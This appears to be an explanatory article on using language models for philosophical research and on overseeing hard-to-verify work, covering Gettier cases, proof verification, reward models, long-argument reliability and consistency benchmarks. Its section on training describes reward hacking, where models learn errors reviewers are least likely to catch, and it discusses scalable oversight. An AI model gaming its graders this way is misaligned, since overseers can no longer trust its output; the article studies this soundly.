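# Automating philosophical research with language models, and overseeing work that is hard to verify

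## Why philosophy is hard to automate and hard to check

Automated philosophical research is the use of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do the work of professional philosophers: analyzing concepts, building arguments, finding counterexamples and answering objections. Language models can already write fluent philosophical text. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Max Noichl (2026) ran an AI detector over 11,954 philosophy papers published since 2021, and it classified around 12% of the text in the 2026 papers as machine-written. It is much harder to establish whether any of that text is good philosophy, because there is no agreed set of correct answers to check it against.

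Much of the demand for automated philosophy comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A lot of alignment work is experimental, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* lists a good deal that is not, such as formalising the notion of an agent, criticising safety plans that nobody can test yet, and assembling the overall case that a system is safe. Carlsmith wants AI to help because human researchers are slow and scarce, and AI may speed up the building of more capable AI before they finish. Decisions about the long-term future raise similar questions, such as which beings matter morally and what people now owe to later generations. Graham Clay's *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (2026) calls the goal "philosophy on demand", meaning judgement deep enough to trust and quick enough to inform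 a decision. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) points out that AI systems will also face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them.

### A worked case: what is knowledge?

A traditional analysis of a concept states conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for it. An analysis of knowledge completes the sentence "S knows that P if and only if ...". One well-known candidate is that P is true, S believes P, and S is justified in believing P. The third condition is meant to exclude beliefs that are true by luck. Someone who believes for no reason that a coin will land heads, and turns out to be right, did not know that it would.

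Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) took three pages to refute the definition in its title. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither of these things. His belief is justified and true, yet hardly anyone would say that it was knowledge.

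Gettier states two assumptions at the start: that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person deduces from it. A defender of the old analysis could challenge either one. Another natural response is to add a fourth condition, that S did not infer the belief from any falsehood. Smith did infer his belief from a falsehood, so the amended analysis correctly implies that he lacks knowledge.

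It fails in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), last revised in January 2026, describes James, who sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, but a real dog is hidden from view a few feet away. James's belief that there is a dog in the field is true and comes straight from perception, with no false step of inference, yet he is right only by luck. Philosophers have since tried many more conditions, but according to the same entry no analysis has won wide acceptance. They also disagree about the method. Stephen Hetherington (2016), in *Gettier problem*, notes that some now question whether knowledge can be analysed at all, and whether the usual intuitions about such cases are as well founded as people assumed.

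A model that has read this literature can retell all of it. To do research, it would have to construct a case that tests a condition nobody has discussed yet. This requires seeing which difference from earlier cases matters, as when the robot dog case was built to involve no inference, unlike the coins case. A reader then has to decide whether the new case works, with only a considered reaction to the story to go on.

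### Conceptual questions and computer-checked proofs

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls questions of this type "conceptual". They have no accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for settling them, but people can still make progress on them by considering arguments. The standard examples are questions about ethics, free will and consciousness. The paper contrasts these with the mathematical question of whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

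Fourteen months later that question had an answer. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct a day later, on four grounds:

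- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof itself.

Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate set of machine checks finished without errors on 21 November. The 22 November draft of Rubinstein's readable account of the argument still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. So mathematicians could be sure of the proof before they could follow it. Some now wait for machine verification before they announce a result. When OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, fully formulated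 in Lean, in September 2026, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster was holding back a related result because its Lean verification had not finished.

Philosophy has nothing like this, and the first of the four grounds explains why. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what people mean by the Riemann hypothesis, which is a small job in mathematics and one that experts had done in advance. The equivalent job in philosophy is nearly all of the work. A programmer could write the three-condition definition of knowledge in Lean and prove that Smith satisfies it, but no proof checker could then establish that Smith lacks knowledge, because what counts as knowledge is in dispute. Cooper and colleagues give "does this formalisation faithfully represent that intuitive concept?" as an example of a conceptual question. Pensatura, the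 system that Clay is building with Caleb Ontiveros, uses Lean on arguments it has formalised. This can expose an invalid step, but it doesn't make the premises any less doubtful.

Some checking is still possible. Cooper and colleagues hold that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, especially when the judge can see what has already been said. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for welfare. Bob could object that our intuitions depend on more than consequences in trolley cases, where saving several people requires killing one. He could also object that the theory struggles with infinite amounts of welfare. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that the trolley objection is more central but will always rest on intuition, and that the infinity objection is easier to make rigorous. They can also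 agree that the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited the theory to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues admit that they have little theoretical justification for thinking arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Their main evidence is that few big philosophical debates have ever ended, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important.

### Fuzzy tasks and tasks that are hard to supervise

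The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has published a scheme that sorts tasks more finely. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, combines two distinctions. One is between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which the alignment researcher Jan Leike described in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in November 2024. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

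The other distinction is how well people can judge the result. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy because nobody can write down exactly what makes the answer right, but anyone can check it at a glance. Deciding what a research paper implies is also fuzzy, and people make systematic errors when they judge the answer. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" only for the second kind.

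Philosophical tasks vary in how easy they are to check. Checking that a formalised argument is valid is crisp. Whether an essay answers the objection it promised to answer is fuzzy, but a careful reader can usually tell. The verdict that Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's cases is also fuzzy. Nearly all epistemologists share it, though Hetherington doubts it and the majority could be wrong. Judging whether a reply defeats an objection, or whether a dozen considerations together favour a theory, is fuzzy and probably hard to supervise.

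We can only say "probably" because showing that a judgement is flawed requires something to measure it against, and here the evidence is indirect. Carlsmith points to widespread and persistent disagreement in philosophy. Where experts hold incompatible views, many of them must be wrong, whichever view is correct. Other fields have made large errors too. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Philosophers seldom have an experiment of that kind. As Carlsmith describes it, they think, argue and come to a view, and nothing afterwards reveals the answer. Carlsmith does find some hope in the fact that philosophers agree fairly well on which work is of top quality, even where they reject its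 conclusions. Their agreement might be enough to train a model to match the best human work, which is a lower bar than finding the truth.

### How a model learns, and who grades it

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Carlsmith treats next-token prediction as the purest case of a "number go up" domain, where an exact measure settles whether there has been progress. But the penalty measures prediction, and the training text presumably holds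 both good and bad conceptual reasoning, as Cooper and colleagues observe, so a model has to get good at predicting both.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts or ratings. For philosophy, these might be journal articles or recorded exchanges of objection and reply. The model shifts towards the style and typical argumentative moves of those texts, and it also picks up their typical mistakes unless someone has removed them.

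In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes outputs like the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the score comes from a reliable check, such as a proof checker or comparison with a known answer, researchers call it a verifiable reward. Models trained to reason at length before answering made rapid progress on coding and mathematics, where such checks exist.

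No check of that sort exists for an essay on free will, so developers often use a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements of quality. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score *r* such that the predicted probability of people preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). If A scores one point higher than B, that probability is about 73%. Developers then use these scores as the reward for training the language model.

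The weakness is that the model learns to produce what people approve of. Suppose readers notice one kind of flaw in an argument nine times in ten and another kind one time in ten. Training against the readers' scores will remove most of the arguments with the first flaw and few of those with the second. Bowkis and colleagues expect that on hard-to-supervise tasks, the errors that survive will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, and that more training can make them harder to spot. Scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task well is called reward hacking.

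Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they could not judge reliably unaided. Some split a question into smaller ones, some have two models argue opposite sides before a judge, and some, like recursive reward modelling, use already trained models to help people evaluate the next ones. How far these methods can extend human judgment is an open question. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average crowd workers could assess new work in string theory, even if the task were broken into parts and they could listen to AI debaters. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the parts will be fuzzy. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often this is the case.

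### The proposal of 2022

The idea of combining these pieces into an artificial philosopher goes back at least to 2022, when a contributor to an online forum asked whether PaLM, then among Google's strongest models, could already write superhuman philosophy with such a system. The contributor counted philosophy as superhuman if human philosophers would find it harder to criticise than anything people had written on the same topic. OpenAI had recently published work on models that criticise their own output, and Google had published work on cascades, programs that chain model calls so that one call's output feeds the next. In the proposed system, one step would generate arguments and examples more or less at random, another would criticise them and another would revise them. Developers would fine-tune the models on the existing literature and add suitable reinforcement. The contributor excluded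 theories that depend on science, and worried that ethics draws on moral intuitions that language does not fully contain.

A Google employee who worked with language models replied that it was not close. The employee said that PaLM was below human level at long text of any kind, especially tightly reasoned text, and that its fluency gave an illusion of reasoning. The employee had taken only undergraduate philosophy but was confident of writing a better paper than any model of the time could.

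This was surely right as a judgement about 2022, but it concerned PaLM and did not address the proposed standard of success. That standard has a problem, because a text can be hard to criticise if it is vague, claims very little, or makes the kind of mistakes that critics miss.

Noichl's prize-winning 2024 essay, *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, reports informal tests of GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Llama 3. These models were better than those of two years earlier, but Noichl still found it hard to keep them making a coherent point throughout a long argument. Simulated debates between several models mostly repeated clichés.

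Justin Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that by the autumn of 2026 peer-reviewed journals had published AI-written articles, and some journals were flooded with AI-generated submissions. Acceptance by a journal is weak evidence of quality in philosophy, because it shows at best that human referees approved of the paper, and Weinberg notes that AI has been writing referee reports too. In *AI for Philosophy*, David Strohmaier (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, calls many of the AI-generated submissions dubious but still expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research.

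An existing system, Pensatura, comes close to the cascade. It coordinates separate AI tasks that investigate sources, develop arguments, examine objections and construct an overall answer, and it keeps the results for later inquiries to use or challenge. Each stored argument lists its premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, and that claim is also open to objection. Clay and Ontiveros describe Pensatura as a working prototype, limited for now to philosophical questions about AI research.

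## Coherence and reliability in long arguments

The models that Noichl tested in 2024 had trouble making one coherent point throughout a long argument. Coherence has several requirements, and a text can meet some but not others. Suppose a model writes a twenty-page essay arguing that it is wrong to eat octopuses.

Every step in a long argument has to be valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from what came before. "If octopuses feel pain, they avoid whatever injured them. They do avoid it. So they feel pain" is invalid, because they might avoid it for some other reason. Each term also has to keep one meaning. If "pain" means a bodily reaction to damage in the experiments on page 3 but an unpleasant feeling in the moral conclusion on page 18, the experiments do not support that conclusion. The argument's claims also have to be consistent with each other. A writer who dismisses pain in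 robots because behaviour never proves feeling cannot later base the case for octopuses on behaviour alone.

A reply to an objection must address that objection. For example, a critic might doubt that an octopus is a single subject that can suffer, because most of its neurons are in its arms. Octopuses do learn quickly, but saying so does not answer this doubt. The conclusion also must not be stronger than the premises support. If the premises show only that octopuses probably feel pain, it does not follow that eating one is always wrong, since someone could kill it painlessly.

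A reader can catch the invalid inference by looking at three sentences, but can catch the shift in the meaning of "pain" only by comparing passages fifteen pages apart. Checking for consistency gets harder as a text gets longer. An essay that makes 50 claims has 1,225 pairs of claims that could conflict, and three claims can contradict each other even when no two of them do.

Even the validity of an argument can be disputed. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) describes two old puzzles about standard deontic logic, a formal theory of obligation and permission. In that logic, "You must post the letter" entails "You must post the letter or burn it", which sounds absurd. "You may eat an apple or a banana" does not entail "You may eat an apple", though almost everyone would infer it. So anyone who checks an argument in ethics has to choose a logic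 first, and philosophers disagree about which one.

### The arithmetic of many steps

If an argument has 50 essential steps and the author gets each one right with probability 0.99, the whole argument is sound with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61. With 0.999 per step, the probability is about 0.95. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to calculate that if each step is right with probability *p*, the chance of a flawless run falls to *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. The chance falls to one half after about 69 steps when *p* is 0.99 and about 693 when *p* is 0.999, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes an argument ten times as long feasible.

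A checker also lowers the error rate per step. If it catches 80% of the errors and the author repairs them, the rate drops from 1% to 0.2%, and the probability that all 50 steps are sound is about 0.90. A proof checker such as Lean catches practically every invalid step, so even a very long formal proof can be reliable.

Reviewers of philosophy also raise false alarms. If the 80% checker persuades the author to abandon one correct step in every 200, the figure falls from 0.90 to about 0.71. A further round by an equally good, independent checker would raise 0.90 to 0.98, but the same checker would probably miss many of the errors it missed the first time.

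These figures assume that errors are independent and that every step is essential. Many philosophical arguments, however, have several separate lines of support. A critic of utilitarianism can raise both the trolley cases and the problem of infinite welfare, and if one objection fails the other may stand. If three arguments for a conclusion each have a 0.61 chance of being sound, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one is sound is about 0.94. If all three rely on a premise that has a 0.8 chance of being true, that chance cannot exceed 0.8, and adding more arguments that rely on the same premise does not raise the limit. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion, but a reader who believed the conclusion on that basis would be right by luck, much like Smith in Gettier's ten-coins example.

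Errors also tend to cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which studies models that must track a changing state, reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. The chance of finishing without an error depends only on the lower rate, because every step before the first mistake is correct. Clustering matters more for revision, since whoever finds one mistake should expect more after it and may do better to redo everything that follows than to patch the one step. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), as tasks get longer, AI agents (models that act through software tools) increasingly make local repairs instead, without going back to check their assumptions.

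### How models do on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested the simple formula on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words. The models received one word per turn and had to keep a running total. All but the smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

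Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was true even of very large models. But for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 did not fall even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In 2025 the best of these models, GPT-5, could add up 2,176 values in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy.

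This is good news for long arguments, but it may not fully apply to essays. The reasoning models' notes did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the planted errors did no harm. Ignoring earlier answers works for a sum, which a model can recompute from the words. In an essay, the claim on page 18 has to build on the definition from page 3, so a model that ignores its earlier text avoids old mistakes but also loses the definitions and claims it should build on.

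On more realistic tasks, the formula can greatly underestimate success. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of dependent requests to simulated software services. If errors were independent, the success rates on single tasks would imply that 41% of 20-task chains succeed, but 74% did. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on. The rest probably arises because a model that copes with the early tasks in an environment tends to cope with the later ones.

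In 77% of the failed 20-task runs, the model did all the work correctly but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer, though nearly all of these cases came from two of the simulated environments. An essay can fail in the same way if its reasoning is sound but its conclusion does not match that reasoning.

There is less evidence on long argued texts. The closest is probably from legal work. *LegalReasonBench*, from the company micro1, grades models on long, realistic legal matters against many separate criteria. In its original evaluations, the top scores were 50.8% for Gemini 4 Argon and 50.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, both recent models, and no model met every criterion on any matter. Meeting every criterion is a demanding standard, since a model that met each of twenty criteria independently half the time would meet all of them about once in a million attempts. But it is close to the standard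 for an argument in which every step is essential.

### Consistency across separate questions

Judging a philosophical answer is hard, but it is often easy to tell that two answers cannot both be right. For example, a model might say the probability that insects are conscious is 0.3. Asked in a fresh conversation, it might say the probability that insects are conscious *and* that farming them is wrong is 0.4. This is a mistake whatever the truth about insects, because the combined claim can be true only if the simple one is. The probability of "A and B" can never be higher than the probability of A.

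Preferences also have to fit together, and in particular they must not run in a circle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If they start with B, they would pay a little to swap it for A, then a little to swap A for C, and then a little to swap C for B. They would end up with B again and less money.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) describes ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), a benchmark built from such constraints. Each constraint applies to the numerical probabilities or preference orderings a model gives in answer to conceptual questions. Models generated close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline screened them. The researchers checked and approved 567 by hand, and only these count towards the index, which combines ACCoRD with two other tests. Hand-checking matters because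 a generated constraint can be faulty. For example, if two questions use "conscious" in different senses, a model may answer them differently without contradicting itself.

A score of 100 on ACCoRD means perfect consistency, and 0 means random guessing. In August 2026 the highest-scoring models were still well below 100, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when models would reach it. They treat a model's inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that we should not trust its reasoning about those questions by default.

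A theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti suggests a way to measure how serious violations are, which counting them does not show, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains. The theorem treats each stated probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. The probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book, which is a combination of bets at those prices that profits whatever happens.

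Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this to forecasts of stock returns. In one case a model gave probability 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to a return in the adjacent range, and 0.8167 to a return in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a unit of each narrow bet, sell a third of a unit of the wide one, and pocket about 0.011 in every outcome. In general, the measure is the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked:

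max over *b* of min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ), where Σᵢ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here *b*ᵢ is the stake on event *i* (negative for a bet against it), *p*ᵢ is the model's probability, and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The result is also the smallest number such that moving each probability by at most that much can make the whole set coherent.

Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. Incoherence grew when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. Both findings are discouraging for philosophy, where claims have many logical connections and questions are often posed through stories.

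Some apparent inconsistencies are harmless. A model asked to write as a utilitarian and then as a Kantian should give different verdicts. *Revealed Rationality* recommends testing a model within one fixed role, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. A model should, however, give the same probability to one event under two descriptions, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a test of this. If the probabilities vary with the wording, the model has no single opinion about the event to check for coherence.

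### Fallacies, premise order and framing

Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have her king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack. But about 60% of people say that it does follow. The erotetic theory of reasoning, one psychological account of this error, holds that people treat the "either ... or" as a question and dismiss the second possibility too early because Sally's king seems to answer it.

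*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used this theory to generate 383 problems that invite a fallacy, and tested 38 models on them. More capable models, as ranked by users' votes, were not correct more often, but a larger share of their errors were the ones the theory predicts for humans (a correlation of 0.36). Reversing the order of the premises reduced fallacies in many models, and it has a similar effect on people. The strongest models tested were from the generation of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, and those that reasoned before answering were allowed only a little reasoning, so current models may well do better. If the shift towards human errors has continued, though, human reviewers are poorly suited to catching the remaining errors, because they are prone to the same mistakes.

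Ozeki and colleagues found similar weaknesses in reasoning about obligation. If an act is obligatory, it is permitted, and if it is not permitted, it is not obligatory. These two inferences are logically equivalent, yet even the best models they tested often accepted one and rejected the other. The models had particular trouble with negation. They also judged inferences partly by whether the conclusion fit common sense, which psychologists call a content effect. This bias is a serious handicap in philosophy, where a conclusion may be surprising or obvious whether the argument for it is good or bad.

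The framing of a question can also change the view a model expresses. *VAL-Bench* (2025) contains 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. Each pair presents opposite sides of a public debate. A model with a settled view should express roughly the same view in both answers, and a judge model scores whether it does. Leading models varied widely in how consistent they were. This suggests a risk that a model writing a long essay will change its position between chapters, depending on whether a chapter opens with a view's supporters or its critics.

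### Consistent and wrong

Consistency tests can reveal that something is wrong with a model's reasoning, but passing all of them gives little assurance that its premises are true. Someone who starts from the premise that only beings with language can suffer can conclude, without contradiction, that dogs and newborn babies never suffer. Andrews and Sarkar give the similar example of a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150% and is perfectly coherent.

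Long tasks can produce this kind of error by themselves. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* describes agents that make a small mistake early, such as a wrong assumption or a missing filter, and reuse it in everything that follows. The output is then wrong but internally consistent, so a reader looking for contradictions would find none.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found evidence that greater consistency can accompany more mistakes. They asked each of ten models to produce something with a given property, such as being an example of a concept, and then asked the same model whether its output had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when asked for an example and 0.67 when asked for something that is *not* an example. The lower figure matters for philosophy because building a counterexample means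 finding a case that falls outside a concept. In a separate medical test, the models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the errors that physicians had identified. This correlation across ten models in one field does not show that making a model more consistent would make it worse, but it is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone.

Agreement between repeated attempts is similarly weak evidence. Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, describe a model that gave the same wrong answer to a problem five times. When it ranked its five solutions repeatedly, the order changed completely, and one solution went from first to last. On reasoning tasks, unstable rankings tended to go with wrong answers, and considering both ranking instability and disagreement between answers often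 made unreliable answers easier to identify. This method is attractive for philosophy because it doesn't require anyone to supply the correct answer. However, the evidence comes from tasks with known answers, and the method would still miss a model that repeats a wrong answer and ranks its solutions consistently.

### Models that revise their own beliefs

Philosophers often deal with inconsistency by seeking reflective equilibrium. They compare general principles with judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure, until the two fit together. If the principle that one should always save the most lives implies that a surgeon may kill one patient to save five, most people give up the principle. At other times, people keep the principle and change their judgement about the case.

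Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson tried a version of this on language models in 2022, in *Judgment Aggregation, Discursive Dilemma and Reflective Equilibrium*. They first explained why models contradict themselves. Suppose one author believes both P and Q, another believes only P, and a third believes only Q. Each is consistent. But two out of three accept P, two out of three accept Q, and two out of three deny "P and Q", so a model that sides with the majority on every sentence contradicts itself. Betz and Richardson trained small models on synthetic texts by simulated authors and found that the models combined the authors' judgements sentence by sentence in roughly this way. Training on the real philosophical literature, whose writers disagree widely, seems likely to have the same effect.

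To fix this, they trained each model further on material generated from its own current beliefs. Over many rounds, the contradictions became fewer and the beliefs settled down. Follow-up work in 2023 extended the approach to degrees of belief, and Andrews and Sarkar count it among the earlier attempts to measure and improve the probabilistic consistency of language models. These experiments used artificial worlds and models far weaker than today's. An old objection to reflective equilibrium also applies, since people who start from different judgements may settle on different views, each in perfect equilibrium. Later researchers have considered using consistency as a reward in training, which raises the same problem.

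### What philosophers missed in 2024

For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 philosophers from 14 American philosophy departments. Those with little or no experience of language models tried GPT-4 during the interview. Some of the philosophers thought models could be useful for teaching undergraduates or getting to know a topic, but none believed that models could reliably help with the substance of philosophical work. They called the models "bland", "boring" and "cowardly".

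The philosophers' complaints make more sense given how they said they worked. Most of their ideas came from noticing a puzzle or tension, usually in conversation or while reading. They wanted a partner who would listen charitably but also push an idea further. The models instead commented neutrally on whatever the user brought up. Ye and colleagues said the models lacked selfhood (memory, beliefs and consistency) and initiative (curiosity and a readiness to act unprompted). If a partner has no views of its own, a philosopher cannot use it to find out which arguments would persuade someone who disagrees.

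Memory has improved most clearly. Chatbots can now carry information from one conversation to the next, and Pensatura's store of arguments serves a similar purpose.

Initiative has partly improved. The agents that Wan and colleagues tested worked through long chains of tasks without further instructions, but they asked for clarification or reported being stuck in only seven of 219 failed runs on the 20-task chains, although both options were available. The philosophers had wanted a partner that also notices problems nobody has pointed out.

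Progress on stable beliefs is harder to establish. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether models defend their answers more often when they are more confident in them, as a model with real convictions should. When a user cast doubt on their answers, the models showed this pattern to a moderate degree, with large differences between models and between sets of questions. Doing well on the questions was a poor guide to whether a model's actions matched its beliefs. In some cases, the match was worse for models whose stated confidence was more accurate.

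## How philosophical skill is measured and where models stand

Measuring philosophical skill, unlike testing consistency, requires someone to judge which arguments are good and compare a model against those judgments. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset that Cooper and colleagues presented in 2025, uses human experts' judgments. Its premise is that experts who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on how good an objection to it is, provided they know what has already been said in the debate.

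Each entry in LMCA contains a position text that makes a claim or an argument, a critique of that text, and ratings of the critique by at least one expert. In August 2026 the dataset had 560 position texts and 1,461 critiques. They cover decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and the risks of AI. Most of the position texts come from books, magazines, blogs and student coursework. Models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version.

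### The seven ratings

Raters score every critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- Centrality: how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness: what share of the critique's own claims is true.
- Clarity: whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down what it argues. A dense but rigorous proof can score 1.
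- Dead weight: how much of the text contributes nothing, such as a complaint about ignored "complexities" that names none of them.
- Single issue: whether the critique sticks to one objection.
- Overall: how good it is, all things considered.

Centrality and strength have a numerical meaning. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each has a probability of 50%, and that either one would make Z true. Z then has a probability of 75%. If X were false, the probability of Z would fall by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. A critique that halves the probability of X has a strength of 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 1/6, which matches the fall in the probability of Z from 75% to 62.5%.

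The product matters more than either factor because raters often could not say which factor was low. For example, a critique may correctly point out that a voting system lacks some property but wrongly add that the property is vital. One rater may see this as a central objection that fails, and another as a successful objection to something peripheral, but both should arrive at a similar product. Raters start the overall rating from that product and then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors, so a perfect refutation in a rambling, mistaken text might get only 0.5.

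Several rules keep raters from scoring critiques too generously. If a position has two equally plausible readings, a critique has to work against both to score well. Saying that most philosophers reject a position adds nothing to a critique's strength, and neither does saying that a policy could have downsides, because anyone who proposes a policy already knows that.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position text in LMCA claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers consider impossible:

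1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. Premise 1 describes what somebody thinks, and premise 2 also looks like a plain description, yet the conclusion is a moral claim.

Premise 2 is a better target for criticism than premise 1. For the argument to work, premise 2 has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it, and that is a moral claim. Premise 1 contains the word "ought" only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks there are no moral obligations can accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God.

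Three experts rated both critiques. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, also rated the critique of premise 1:

| Dimension | Critique of premise 1, experts' average | Critique of premise 1, Claude Opus 4 | Critique of premise 2, experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.03 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
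| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

This was one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset. Its written reasoning came close to the right answer by identifying premise 1 as a description of a belief, but then concluded that the belief "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict after little reasoning. With worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these errors.

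The example also shows why one overall impression would be a poor basis for the ratings. The bad critique's only fault is that it is wrong; it is clear, concise and addresses the central part of the argument.

### How far the experts agree

Rating a short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes. Raters do not see who or what wrote it, or how others have rated it. When their overall scores differ widely, they discuss the case, and anyone who has overlooked something can add a new rating while the original stays on record.

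To find out how well this works, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. The group then spent seven to eight hours discussing the ratings in meetings. They were to change a rating only because of something about the argument, not just because a colleague disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the absolute differences, with half the weight on the overall rating. The experts' ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the group's final average before discussion, and 0.058 to 0.069 away afterward. The ratings from GPT-5, then the best model, were 0.169 away.

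This comparison slightly favours the experts, because their own final ratings went into the average. The gap also appears without that advantage. On 209 critiques that both Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208.

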